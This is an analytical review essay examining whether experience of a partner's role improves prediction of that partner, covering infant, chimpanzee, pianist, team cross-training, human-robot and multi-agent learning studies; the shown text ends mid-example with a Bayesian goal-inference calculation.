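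Passing the test may not require any idea of seeing. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* raises the possibility that people with long experience of opaque barriers have learned that others don't interact with objects behind them. A participant could then predict the blindfolded adult correctly from a rule about barriers and behaviour. This is a serious problem for research on whether infants or apes have the concept of seeing. It matters less for prediction, because an infant couldn't use the rule without knowing which blindfolds were opaque, and infants could only have learned that by wearing them.

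The positive results are therefore good evidence that infants, and apparently apes in some tasks, can use their own experience to predict what others will do. They aren't evidence that this experience is necessary, because the experimenters deliberately removed every other source of information about the blindfolds. An infant who had watched a few blindfolded adults bump into furniture might have reached the same conclusion without wearing a blindfold.

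### Children and a second role

Tomasello (2019), in *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, describes a study in which 18-month-olds learned one part of a simple joint activity, such as putting things on a toy while an adult held it steady, and could quickly switch to the other part. When an adult tickled an infant's arm, the infant often tickled the adult's arm instead of its own. *The emergence of social cognition in three young chimpanzees* reports that the three chimpanzees it studied showed no ability to reverse roles in this way.

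These observations show that infants can switch roles, but not that playing one role makes the other easier. Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, came closer to the comparison Heyes had asked for. They tested chimpanzees and children aged three and five on two tasks in which partners had to perform different actions to succeed. Some subjects attempted role B with no experience of the task, while others had already played role A with a different partner. Both species coordinated the two roles, but only the children benefited from having played A first.

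The children had changed partners as well as roles, so they can't have been relying on familiarity with one person's habits. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that children who take part in a joint activity form a "birds-eye-view" of it that includes both roles, and that chimpanzees don't. This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. A child who has played A has also watched somebody play B and learned how the apparatus works. Either could help her do better in role B without making her better at predicting her new partner.

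It is also unclear whether the chimpanzees learned from reversing roles. In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022), Tomasello writes that they learned nothing about role B from having played role A. Warren, McEwen and Call (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that chimpanzees learned 50 per cent faster after reversing roles, but that the difference was not statistically significant. If it is the same experiment, it failed to detect a reliable gain but did not show that there was none. Tomasello also notes that the task was complex and may have been especially hard to learn from the other role. In a simpler task, in which each partner needed a different tool, most chimpanzees who held both tools gave their partner the right one.

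Warren and colleagues dealt with the apparatus problem by giving some chimpanzees the same experience without a partner. A grape sat at the far end of a small see-saw. When the see-saw tipped, the grape rolled onto a strip of paper, and the chimpanzee could pull the paper to get it. For five chimpanzees, a woman tipped the see-saw by hand. For the other five, she turned away and a weighted lever appeared to fall on it by itself. After 100 trials, the chimpanzees had 12 more in which nobody tipped the see-saw, but they could reach it and try to tip it themselves.

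Having had a partner made no difference to how often the chimpanzees succeeded, and three in each group got at least one grape. However, two of those who had worked with the woman pressed the see-saw down by hand as she had done, six times each, while the others who succeeded used the paper strip or a stick as a lever. The two might have learned her part while doing their own, but it is also quite likely that they were in the same group by chance. If two of the ten chimpanzees were going to press the see-saw whatever their training, the probability that both would be in the partnered group is 5/10 × 4/9, or about 22 per cent. Warren and colleagues also warn that individual differences could explain the result.

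Even complete experience of a partner's position may not teach an animal how to coordinate with a new partner. In another experiment that Tomasello reviews, pairs of chimpanzees could get food from any of several boxes, but only if both chose the same one. The two positions were alike, as in the corridor, so each animal already had experience of what its partner was doing. After enough trials, some pairs settled on a particular box. When the experimenters then mixed the successful pairs, the new partners took just as long to agree as the original ones had, so learning which box to choose had not helped them with a stranger. Children coordinated quickly, and faster with each new partner, often by talking about what they were going to choose. Tomasello thinks the children understood that the aim was to choose the same box, whichever it was. Both species had practised the task from the same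 kind of position, so they must have differed in what they learned from the practice.

### Role reversal with artificial agents

Researchers can control the earlier experience of a software agent much more easily than that of a chimpanzee that has seen people point all its life. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) offers small grid worlds for testing artificial agents on abilities that psychologists have studied in children. One of its case studies recreates an experiment from cognitive science to examine how knowledge transfers when an agent reverses roles. The agents learn by reinforcement, meaning that training strengthens actions that lead to reward.

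An experiment of this kind can include the comparison that was missing from the early work with chimpanzees. One agent learns role A with a partner, while an asocial control practises with the same objects alone. Both then learn role B. If they had equal practice and the agent that had a partner learns B faster, familiarity with the objects can't be the reason. The experimenter can also repeat the training many times from different random starting points, so the result needn't depend on two unusual animals.

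A reinforcement-learning agent may not carry anything over from one role to the other. While it plays A, training rewards it for choosing A's actions well. It needs to represent its partner's actions only as far as they affect its own choices, and it needn't learn how to produce them. A child playing A may be learning about both roles because she is curious or expects to play the other role later. If an agent gained nothing from playing A, that might therefore be better evidence about its training than about the value of role experience.

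The partners in these grid worlds follow a programmer's script. Kovač and colleagues present them as a manageable first step, and stress that real people have changing intentions, moods and preferences. An agent that takes over a scripted partner's role is therefore no more likely to pick up human habits than the cook in the simulated kitchen was. The experiment can show whether a particular kind of agent transfers knowledge between roles, but finding out whether that knowledge helps it predict people would require testing it with people.

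### Practising the partner's part of a duet

Piano duets allow a more precise measurement. The two pianists play different parts, and each must predict when the other's notes will come, because a pianist who waits to hear a note will play too late to match it. Skilled ensembles typically keep the gaps between notes meant to coincide to about 30 to 50 milliseconds.

Ragert, Schroeder and Keller (2013), in *Knowing too little or too much*, studied 20 pianists, each of whom played in two of 20 pairs. None had played with their partners before. Two weeks before each session, the pianists received the music for two little-known nineteenth-century duets. They practised both parts of one duet and only their own part of the other. During the session, partners sat facing away from each other and heard each other through headphones. They recorded each piece six times, without rehearsing together before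 or between recordings.

The researchers analysed the keystrokes of only 14 pairs, because they lost one pair's data to a technical fault and excluded five more with unusually large or small timing gaps. The average size of the gaps didn't depend reliably on whether the pianists had practised both parts. Surprisingly, though, the gaps varied more when the pianists had practised both parts than when they knew only their own.

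The variability of the gaps between two pianists' notes can change while their average size does not. If one pianist plays four notes 20 milliseconds ahead of her partner, the gaps are +20, +20, +20 and +20. If she is alternately early and late, they are +20, −20, +20 and −20. The average size is 20 milliseconds both times, but the gap is constant in the first performance and changes by 40 milliseconds from note to note in the second. Ragert and her colleagues measured this inconsistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average time between beats. A standard deviation of 25 milliseconds at two beats a second would give 25/500, or 5 per cent. Dividing by the time between beats matters because slower music usually has more variable gaps, and the pianists sped up over the six recordings.

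Body movements gave the opposite result. The researchers tracked markers on each pianist's head and torso and calculated the mutual information between the partners' movements, which is how much knowing one person's movement reduces uncertainty about the other's:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))]

Here P(x,y) is the probability that one pianist's head moves at speed x while the other's moves at speed y, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each speed separately. If each head moves fast half the time and slowly half the time, the mutual information is one bit when their speeds always match and zero when they are unrelated.

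Pianists who had practised both parts moved in a coordinated way from the first recording, and this hardly changed afterwards. Those who had practised only their own part started with less coordinated movements and improved over the six recordings. The pianists couldn't see each other, so they can't have been copying each other's swaying.

Ragert and colleagues explain the two results by the timescales involved. Pianists tend to sway with whole phrases, which are set by the music and vary little between players. A pianist who has practised her partner's part knows where its phrases end, so she can anticipate them. Keystrokes also depend on personal style, since one player will linger slightly on a note that another plays early. Practising the partner's part at home teaches her how she would play it herself, so when she plays with a stranger, she predicts the right notes with her own timing.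 Some of the stranger's notes come earlier than she expects and some later, which makes the gaps between their keystrokes more variable but not necessarily larger on average. This would be the kind of egocentric error that simulation theorists describe, caused by role experience.

The explanation fits the data well, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't measure the pianists' predictions directly. If the pianists were using their own style to predict a stranger, their disadvantage should have shrunk as they heard the stranger play. Consistency improved over the six recordings, but the researchers found no sign that the gap between the two conditions was narrowing. With only 14 pairs, they could easily have missed a modest change. Another possible explanation is that pianists who had two weeks to learn both parts may have practiced their own part less, and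 so played it less steadily.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the pianists needed to play the partner's part or only to know it. Those who practised one part received no music for the other, so they lacked both the notes and the experience of playing them. A third group that had read the score or listened to a recording might have swayed together just as well from the start. The pianists who practised only their own part became more coordinated just by hearing the other part during the recordings. At least for phrase structure, pianists seem able to acquire the knowledge by either playing the part or listening to it.

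### Playing with oneself

If the pianists' own style was getting in the way, a partner with the same style should be easier to predict. Ragert and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Keller and colleagues (2007) that tested almost exactly this. Pianists recorded one part of several duets. Months later, they played the other part along with recordings of themselves and of other people. They kept time best with their own recordings.

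The usual explanation is that a pianist predicts the notes she hears by simulating how she would play them. When the recording is her own, the same system that produced the notes is predicting them, which meets Goldman's condition that the simulator and the target should work in a similar way about as fully as two performances can. A theory-theorist could reply that pianists might instead predict from what they know about their own habits. After several months they probably did not remember the exact timing of each note, but they could still have known that they tend to slow down before a cadence.

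The experiment is more about similarity than about experience of a role. Having played a part helps a pianist predict someone who plays it as she does, and the closest match is herself. We can infer little from this advantage about how well she would predict someone very different. She also had to do all the adjusting because a recording can't respond to her, whereas live partners can adjust to each other.

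Brain stimulation can test more directly whether pianists use their own movement system to predict a partner. According to *Distinct and content-specific neural representations of self- and other-produced actions*, simulation theories of joint action hold that people anticipate a partner's actions with the same forward models they use for their own. A forward model converts a command to move into a prediction of what the movement will look, feel or sound like. People acquire these models by practising an action, and training makes them more precise. If this is how pianists predict a partner's notes, disturbing the part of the brain that controls the relevant movements should disrupt the prediction, but only in pianists who have practised those movements.

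Novembre and colleagues (2014) tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held near the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs activity in a small area of the brain. According to *Musical Interaction Reveals Music as Embodied Language*, pianists played the right-hand part of a piece and had to follow gradual tempo changes in the left-hand part, which a partner played. Half of the pianists had rehearsed the left-hand part beforehand. The researchers applied a double pulse to the brain area that controls the left hand, which the pianists weren't using. Under this stimulation, pianists who had rehearsed the left-hand part followed the tempo less accurately than those who hadn't.

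*Cortico-cerebellar audio-motor regions coordinate self and other in musical joint action* takes the disruption as evidence that pianists use their own motor system to simulate a partner's part if they have practised it. An earlier experiment by Novembre and colleagues, summarised in *A conceptual review on action-perception coupling in the musicians' brain*, supports this interpretation. Pianists who had learned both hands of a piece played the right-hand part while their left arm rested. A single pulse to the brain area for that arm produced a stronger muscle response when they believed a hidden partner was playing the left-hand part than when nobody was playing it. The difference remained when they couldn't hear the supposed partner, and it was larger in people who scored higher on a questionnaire about taking others' perspectives.

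The disruption experiment is the best evidence in this group that role experience changes how people predict a partner. Both groups of pianists heard the same kind of tempo changes and received the same stimulation, but the stimulation interfered more with those who had played the other part. General knowledge of music or familiarity with the task can't easily explain that difference. But the experiment also counts against the idea that a pianist must have played a part to follow it. The pianists who had never rehearsed the left-hand part had no practised movements for the stimulation to disrupt, and they were more accurate than the other group during it. They must have followed the tempo in some other way, perhaps by tracking the beat or by correcting each error as it occurred, as a drummer can without predicting anything.

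## Exchanging roles in team training

In cross-training, members of a working team learn each other's jobs while preparing to work together, whereas the pianists learned their partners' parts alone. Cross-training takes three forms. In positional clarification, someone tells team members what a teammate's job involves. In positional modelling, they watch the teammate do it, and in positional rotation they do it themselves. Only rotation gives them experience of the role. If people have to do a job to predict whoever normally does it, teams that rotate should coordinate better than teams that have only listened or watched.

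Psychologists usually explain the benefits of cross-training in terms of shared mental models. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) describes these as an overlapping understanding of things such as one another's objectives, roles, tasks and whereabouts, which lets team members predict how teammates will perform and when they may need help. According to DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), members of medical and military teams need similar models to anticipate each other's actions, because their tasks are urgent and highly interdependent. In a kitchen, a cook and a plate-fetcher who both expect the soup to go out before the fish can predict each other's next move without asking. If the head chef actually wanted the fish first, their models would still be similar, but both would be wrong. A team's models can therefore be similar without being accurate,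 and similarity and accuracy may have different effects.

### Being told, watching and doing

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, studied 40 three-person teams performing a simulated radar task. Teams whose members had rotated through each other's positions knew more about those positions than teams without cross-training. But cross-training made an important difference only when the workload was high. The researchers suggest that cross-training may help teams coordinate without talking. That would fit this pattern, because operators who are too busy to ask what a teammate is about to do have to predict it. The experiment is good evidence that rotation is better than no cross-training when the workload is high. It can't show that rotation is better than a briefing or a demonstration, because the comparison teams had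 neither.

Sabella (2000), in *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, tested the two forms of cross-training that involve no role experience. In the study, 45 teams of three psychology undergraduates flew missions on a helicopter simulator. Being told about teammates' jobs or watching teammates do them made the teams' mental models more accurate and more similar. Teams with more accurate models coordinated better, but teams with more similar models did not. Sabella had also expected cross-training to matter more in complex environments, but found no such effect. This is slightly at odds with the radar result, although a complex task is not necessarily a busy one.

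*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments with computer simulations, one with 45 teams, which is probably the helicopter experiment, and one with 49. In both, cross-training helped teams develop shared models of how they should work together. Teams with better shared models performed better because they coordinated better. However, the results were inconsistent on how deep the cross-training had to go, and we would need to know that to say whether doing a job is better than watching it.

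A later paper, *Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013), cites both of these papers for the claim that rotation is the form most strongly correlated with better team performance. That seems too strong, because one paper found no consistent answer about depth and the other compared rotation only with no rotation.

There is somewhat better evidence that doing a job teaches more than a short introduction to it. In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2000) tested a "conceptual" version of cross-training that was meant to take less time than the full version. They found only weak evidence that full cross-training improved performance, and even weaker evidence that the conceptual version did. The effect on knowledge was clearer. In *Measuring Team Knowledge*, Cooke, Salas and Kiekel (2003) report that teams with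 full cross-training learned more about the task and about working as a team than teams with the conceptual version or none. But if the conceptual version saved time as intended, the teams that received it also had less training, and they might have learned just as much by watching for as long as the full training lasted.

A medical experiment came closer to giving both groups the same amount of practice. *Effects of Cross-Training on Medical Teams’ Teamwork and Collaboration* describes pairs of residents, one physician and one pharmacist. Each pair studied a video module and then treated a simulated patient in critical condition. In the cross-trained pairs, the physician learned the pharmacist's task of calculating drug doses, the pharmacist learned to intubate, and they treated the patient in these exchanged roles. The other pairs trained in their own roles. In a final assessment, with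 everyone in their own role, teamwork had improved by 6.11 per cent in the cross-trained pairs and 3.24 per cent in the others. This suggests that practising a partner's job can improve teamwork more than spending the same time on one's own. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of role experience, though, because the cross-trained residents had also watched a video about their partner's task, and the video alone may have produced the larger improvement.

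Learning another job may also be harder for people who are still learning their own. Among the clinical staff interviewed for *Authentic roles matter*, those with less experience tended to think cross-training made learning worse, while those with more experience tended to like it.

Perturbation training may prepare teams for surprises better than cross-training, even when cross-training teaches people about each other's jobs. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared three kinds of training in 26 teams that flew simulated uninhabited aircraft. Some teams cross-trained, some learned standard procedures, and the rest had perturbation training, in which the experimenters restricted how members could interact so that they had to find new ways of coordinating. Three of the nine missions tested how well the teams adapted to novel situations. Cross-training increased shared knowledge of teamwork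 and gave the highest average score on one of those missions, but the perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than both other groups on the remaining two. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007), a meta-analysis, similarly concludes that training in coordination and adaptation contributes more to team performance than cross-training does. Teams apparently need more than knowledge of each other's jobs, and that knowledge may not be what they need most.

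### How a robot can exchange roles with a person

Nikolaidis and Shah adapted positional rotation for a team of one person and one industrial robot. The person places screws in three positions on a workbench, and the robot drills them. People differ in how they like to do even this simple task. Some place all the screws from right to left and then have the robot drill them in that order, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next. Nikolaidis and Shah point out that a robot finely tuned to one worker is therefore unlikely to suit another. Like the walker in the corridor, the robot lacks information about its partner, in this case how that person prefers to work.

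They describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It has four components:

- a set of states *s*, the possible configurations of the workbench
- a set of actions *a* that the robot can take, such as drilling a particular screw
- transition probabilities *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the chance that the workbench will go from state *s* to state *s*′ when the robot takes action *a*
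- rewards *R*(*s*, *a*), the immediate value of taking action *a* in state *s*.

In this model, all the uncertainty about the next state comes from the person, so *T* is the robot's forecast of what the person will do. *R* represents what the person wants the robot to do. The robot uses both to calculate the policy with the highest expected total reward, discounting rewards by 10 per cent for each step into the future.

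Training alternates between two phases. In the forward phase, each partner does their own job. The person places screws, the robot drills according to its current policy, and afterwards the robot updates *T* by counting what the person did. The designers start the count with some imaginary observations, and use more of them if they are more confident in their initial forecast. Suppose they start with four, two of the person placing the next screw on the left and two of the person placing it on the right. If the person then goes left in the next three rounds, the forecast for left rises from 2/4 to 5/7 (about 71 per cent). With 40 imaginary observations, split equally, it would rise only to 23/43 (about 53 per cent).

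In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places the screws. The robot then increases the reward for each action the person took with the drill:

*R*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*(*s*, *a*) + *r*

The constant *r* has to be large enough to outweigh the starting values. For example, the robot might initially assign a reward of 1 to waiting and 0 to drilling when one screw is in place. If the person drills at once and *r* is 2, the reward for drilling rises to 2. The robot then recalculates its policy and gets its own job back in the next forward phase, where, leaving later rewards aside, it will drill at once.

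While the robot is placing screws, it chooses each placement by drawing at random from *T*. If it forecasts that the person would go left 71 per cent of the time, it goes left itself 71 per cent of the time. The robot therefore has role experience, but it learns nothing about the person from its own placements, because it updates *T* only after the forward phase, when it has watched the person place screws. Rotation gives the robot demonstrations of how the person would like the drilling done. It could learn from those demonstrations in the same way if somebody else placed the screws.

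The procedure is therefore rather different from what its name suggests. A human trainee who rotates into a teammate's job is supposed to discover what the job is like. The robot instead learns to predict what the person will do by observing them, as a theory-theorist would recommend, and learns what the person wants when the person shows it.

### What the experiment found

The experimenters recruited 36 participants from MIT. Before training, each participant described in speech and in writing how they preferred to do the task, and the experimenters started the robot with a policy that clearly differed from that preference. They then randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of training in a virtual environment. The cross-training group alternated roles with the robot. The comparison group always placed screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot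 learned from these ratings using Sarsa(λ), a common form of reinforcement learning, with settings the experimenters had tuned for this task. After training, all participants did the task with a real robot.

| Measure | Cross-training | Reward signals | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drilling actions that matched the robot's policy | 0.96 | 0.75 | 36 |
| Time with both partners moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s | 20 |
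| Time the person was idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s | 20 |
| Time the robot was idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s | 20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People who had cross-trained also trusted the robot more to "do the right thing at the right time", rating it 3.84 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 in the other group.

Nikolaidis and Shah call the measure in the first row mental model similarity. After training, participants went through the task on a screen and marked which drilling action they wanted at each stage. The score is the proportion of those actions that the robot's policy also contained. It is a good measure of whether the robot had learned what people wanted it to do, but not of whether the robot could predict where they would put the next screw, because it doesn't include their placements.

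The robot's forecasts do enter into a second measure, the entropy rate:

*H* = −Σ *μ*(*s*) Σ *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′) log *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′)

The first sum is over states *s* and the second over the states *s*′ that might follow. *π*(*s*) is the drilling action the person prefers in state *s*, and *μ*(*s*) is how often that state occurs. The entropy rate is the robot's average uncertainty about what the person will do next. This uncertainty is one bit if the robot gives two placements equal probability, and about 0.47 bits if it gives one of them 90 per cent. By the last round of training, uncertainty had fallen significantly more in the cross-training group (p = 0.04).

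This result doesn't establish that exchanging roles made the robot better at predicting people. The researchers calculated *T* by the same counting method in both groups, and in the comparison group the robot didn't use it to choose actions, so the groups must have differed in the observations counted. Cross-trained people may have behaved more consistently, or the robot may have had more relevant observations of them. *T* keeps a separate count for each action the robot takes, and the entropy rate uses only the counts for the actions the person prefers. A robot that often drilled at the wrong moment would rarely observe how the person responded when it drilled at the right one, so its forecast for that case would stay close to the starting guess. Cross-training could therefore reduce uncertainty simply by getting the robot to do what the person wanted sooner. Low entropy also isn't the same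 as accuracy, since a forecast can be confident and wrong, and Nikolaidis and Shah don't report how often the robot's forecasts were correct.

The entropy result covers only the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout training. Leaving out the other eight is understandable, because the record of someone who switches partway through mixes two patterns. But the type of training could have affected who switched, and if it did, the people left in the two groups may not be comparable. Among those who cross-trained, the entropy rate after the last round differed significantly between people who had switched preferences and those who had not.

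The times in the table come from an even smaller group, the 20 people who said they preferred to place the next screw while the robot was drilling the last one. This restriction also makes sense, since someone who wants to place every screw first will spend less time moving alongside the robot. The 71 per cent increase in simultaneous movement is correct for this group (5.44 is 1.71 times 3.18). Nikolaidis and Shah also report that cross-trained people spent 41 per cent less time idle, but their own averages give a reduction of 29 per cent; 41 per cent is how much longer the comparison group waited. The difference is still considerable, but its size is quite uncertain because the 20 people were divided between two groups.

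### What made the difference

The two groups differed in more than whether they exchanged roles. People who cross-trained showed the robot what to do, while the others rated what it had done. Suppose two screws are in place, and the robot can drill the first, drill the second or wait. A demonstration identifies the action the person wants, whereas a rating of "bad" rules out only one of the three. The robot's learning method differed too. It planned ahead using an explicit forecast of the person in the cross-trained group, and adjusted its estimates from ratings in the other. Better information or a better method could explain why the robot matched people's wishes more closely after cross-training, even if exchanging roles contributed nothing.

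Demonstrations weren't strictly necessary either, because a description was enough for a task this small. Every participant had already explained how they wanted to do the task, and the experimenters used these explanations to give the robot a policy that each person would dislike. They could have given it the right one, but didn't because that would have made the test trivial. A written description would work less well in a kitchen, where the cook couldn't list in advance everything that might happen during an evening.

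It is more plausible that the exchange helped the people. Nikolaidis and Shah note that some participants in the comparison group stood idle because they weren't sure what the robot would do next, and some stood back while it was moving. People who had done the drilling may have had a better idea of how long it takes and when it is safe to reach in. But a simpler explanation for their confidence is that the robot did almost exactly what they wanted, so they could predict it from their own preferences. Elsewhere this would risk an egocentric error, but here the training had made their expectations accurate. The experimenters didn't ask people to forecast the robot's actions, so we can't tell whether drilling taught them anything more about what the robot would do.

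Shah's explanation, as MIT News reported it, was that cross-training involves both partners more. This is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on either partner seeing the task from the other's side. Cross-training also took slightly longer, though the researchers couldn't measure by how much because participants often interrupted the training to talk to them. Comparing two groups that gave the robot the same demonstrations, only one of which exchanged roles, would separate most of these explanations.

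*Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), a journal version of the work, again compares cross-training with standard reinforcement learning. Some later summaries give the role exchange more credit than the algorithm justifies. For example, *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* states that the robot learned a model of human behaviour by switching roles with the worker. The training did include switching, but the robot learned that model in the phase when it and the worker were in their original roles.

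In these experiments the training schedule determined when the partners switched roles. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied when people choose to switch. Twenty-one chess players each shared a side with a chess program. On every turn the player chose either to name the type of piece and let the program pick the move, or to let the program name the piece and pick the move themselves. In more than 1,100 decisions, the players mostly kept the role they had. When they switched, their gaze wandered more over the board and the moves that followed tended to be worse. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether having held both roles made the players better at predicting the program.

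### When the person changes

Nikolaidis (2014), in *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, found that the policies robots learned in this way were not robust to changes in people's behaviour after training. One likely reason is that the rotation phase increases rewards only in states that came up while the person was drilling. If someone who has always worked from the left starts on the right, this may produce a configuration for which the robot has no demonstration.

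His solution was to have the robot treat the person's preference as hidden and infer it. The robot learns a model of its users from examples of people and robots doing the task together, then plans for the possibility that its current partner's preference differs from the one it first assumed. On data from the place-and-drill experiments, the resulting policy was more robust than the earlier ones as people departed further from their original behaviour. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) contrasts cross-training, which builds an individual model for each person, with this approach, which infers what type of person the robot is working with. In an experiment, human participants found that the robot anticipated their actions. A robot that infers its partner's type can revise its forecast while the two are working, and in principle it could do this without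 ever having taken the person's role.

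## Using one's own policy to predict a partner

Nikolaidis's later robot had to learn from examples of people doing the task before it could infer what type of person it was working with. An agent without such examples still has one model of how a player might behave, its own policy. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built agents that use this model to infer other players' goals, a machine version of what philosophers call simulation. Each agent observes the other player's actions, searches for the goal that would have made its own policy produce them, and can then use that goal to predict the next action.

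### From action to goal

The agent's policy is a neural network with three inputs: the state of the game from the agent's own position, the agent's goal, and its estimate of the partner's goal. The output is a probability for each possible action. To interpret the partner, the agent runs the same network with the places exchanged, so that the partner's position and estimated goal go where its own would normally go. If the partner has just taken action *a* in state *s*, the agent adjusts its estimate *z* of the partner's goal:

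*z* ← *z* + *η* ∇<sub>*z*</sub> log *π*(*a* | *s*, *z*, *z*<sub>own</sub>)

Here *π* is the agent's own policy, and the gradient ∇<sub>*z*</sub> is the direction in which to change *z* to make the partner's action more probable under that policy. The constant *η* sets the size of the adjustment. The estimate starts evenly spread over all the possible goals, and in most of the experiments the agent made ten adjustments at each step of the game. Reinforcement learning updates the network only after the game ends. During the game, the agent also takes the estimated goal as an input when choosing its own actions.

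The last input, *z*<sub>own</sub>, is the agent's real goal, which the partner cannot see, so the method treats the partner as if it had guessed that goal correctly. Simulation theorists would call this a failure to quarantine one's own knowledge.

Raileanu and colleagues tried the method in three small grid games. In the first, two players share a board with four coins in each of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and both receive the same reward at the end:

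reward = (coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

Collecting all eight useful coins would earn 32, while collecting all twelve would earn only 16. Each player has ten moves, so picking up nearby coins in the partner's colour helps, but only if the player knows which colour that is. Agents that inferred the partner's goal collected more coins of the partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents with no model of the partner collected the two colours equally often, as did two kinds that learned to predict the partner's next action without inferring a goal. The action-predicting agents forecast about half of their partners' moves correctly, compared with one in five for guessing evenly among the five possible moves, but they did not benefit from this.

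In the second game, two players competed for scarce items that both needed to complete their recipes. The agents that inferred goals won about 75 to 80 per cent of their games against each of the other kinds of agent, except those that were given the opponent's true goal, to which they clearly lost.

These results show that inferring a partner's goal is useful, but they are weaker evidence for using one's own policy to infer it. The agents that predicted actions with a separate network neither reused their own policies nor explicitly represented the partner's goal. Testing an agent that inferred goals with a separate network would have shown which difference mattered.

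### A game with two task positions

The third game is directly relevant to role experience. Five goals lie behind five doors, and each door stays open only while somebody stands on its switch across the room. One player has to stand on the right switch while the other walks through the door, so the player at the switch must infer its partner's goal. Both earn the reward when either reaches its own goal. At the start of each game, the researchers drew two players at random from a pool of five and hid their identities, so that no agent could specialise in one position and rely on recognising a partner that specialised in the other.

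Raileanu and colleagues point out that an agent can use its own policy to interpret somebody walking to a door only if it has learned to walk to doors itself. They found that their agents did learn both positions. These agents did better on average than the other kinds of agent, but by a smaller margin than in the other games. They also took longer to identify the partner's goal, which left less time to act on it.

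Role experience was therefore necessary for this method, but not for doing fairly well at the task. The agents with a separate network that learned to predict the partner from the partner's actions did only slightly worse. The experiment included no agents trained in only one position, so it doesn't show how much training in the second position added.

In roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes across the three games, the agents identified their partner's goal and kept the right answer until the end. But all the partners were artificial agents that had learned the same games. Raileanu and colleagues left it to future work to test the method with unfamiliar partners and with players who differ from the agent, and a human partner would be both unfamiliar and different.

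### An observer that has never acted

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to predict the actions of agents in a world where the network itself never acted. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, a second summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next action. Because the network trains on many agents, it learns both what they have in common and how to identify an individual from a few observations. Philosophers who use "theory" broadly would say that it acquires a theory of these agents.

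In one experiment, agents had to reach a first target in a maze and then fetch a preferred object. Some were blind, some saw only the squares around them and had no memory, and some had the same limited sight but also had memory. The observer trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones. It correctly predicted that blind agents would continue until they hit a wall and that agents with memory would explore. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls to the right and those that followed them to the left, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

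The observer also passed a version of the test with Maxi's chocolate. An agent saw its preferred object, then walked away to the first target. Sometimes the objects swapped places while the agent was too far away to see. The observer saw the swap but predicted that the agent would go back to the old location. It could do this even if it had never seen a swap in training, though it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps affected the agents.

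A network that sees the whole maze and has never moved through it can therefore predict a blind agent, which is good evidence that role experience is not strictly necessary for predicting artificial agents. The observer instead needs a suitable population to learn from. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, an observer trained on agents with strong individual habits predicted similar agents best and did worse on more erratic ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues didn't test any of their observers on people.

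### Assuming that the partner plans well

Inverse planning predates both methods and lies between them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, infer a goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The second factor is how probable the goal was beforehand. The first comes from a model of a rational planner. In a maze, for example, each step has a cost proportional to its length, and the planner calculates the cheapest route to each goal. The model assumes that people usually take the best action but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A parameter, *β*, sets how reliably they choose the best action. To forecast what somebody will do next, the observer averages over the goals they might have:

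P(next action | actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions)

Like the agents that use their own policies to predict others, this observer can make predictions in a new maze without much data on what others did there. But its planner is a general model of rational action, which need not match the observer's own behavior. That makes the planner more like a theory, although its main assumption comes from the designers rather than from data.

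Baker and colleagues tested their account by showing people animated dots moving through mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people judged which of three goals a dot was heading for. A version of the model that allowed goals to change had a correlation of 0.97 with their judgments. A simple rule, that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards, achieved 0.96, so most of the mazes hardly distinguished the two. The rule failed mainly when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier route was informative. For example, a dot that has gone around a wall with a gap in it probably isn't heading for something directly behind the gap.

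This is evidence about how people interpret movement. It doesn't show that people move as the planner would, because the researchers compared the model with participants' judgments about dots. An AI that used inverse planning might agree with human onlookers about where a pedestrian was going even when both were wrong.

### A left turn

Suppose a delivery robot meets a person at a junction in a hospital. The person is going either to the lift, goal A, or to the exit, goal B, and the two are equally likely. The robot would itself turn left with probability 0.9 if it were going to the lift and 0.2 if it were going to the exit. The person turns left. Using its own policy, the robot calculates the probability that the person is going to the lift:

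P(A | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

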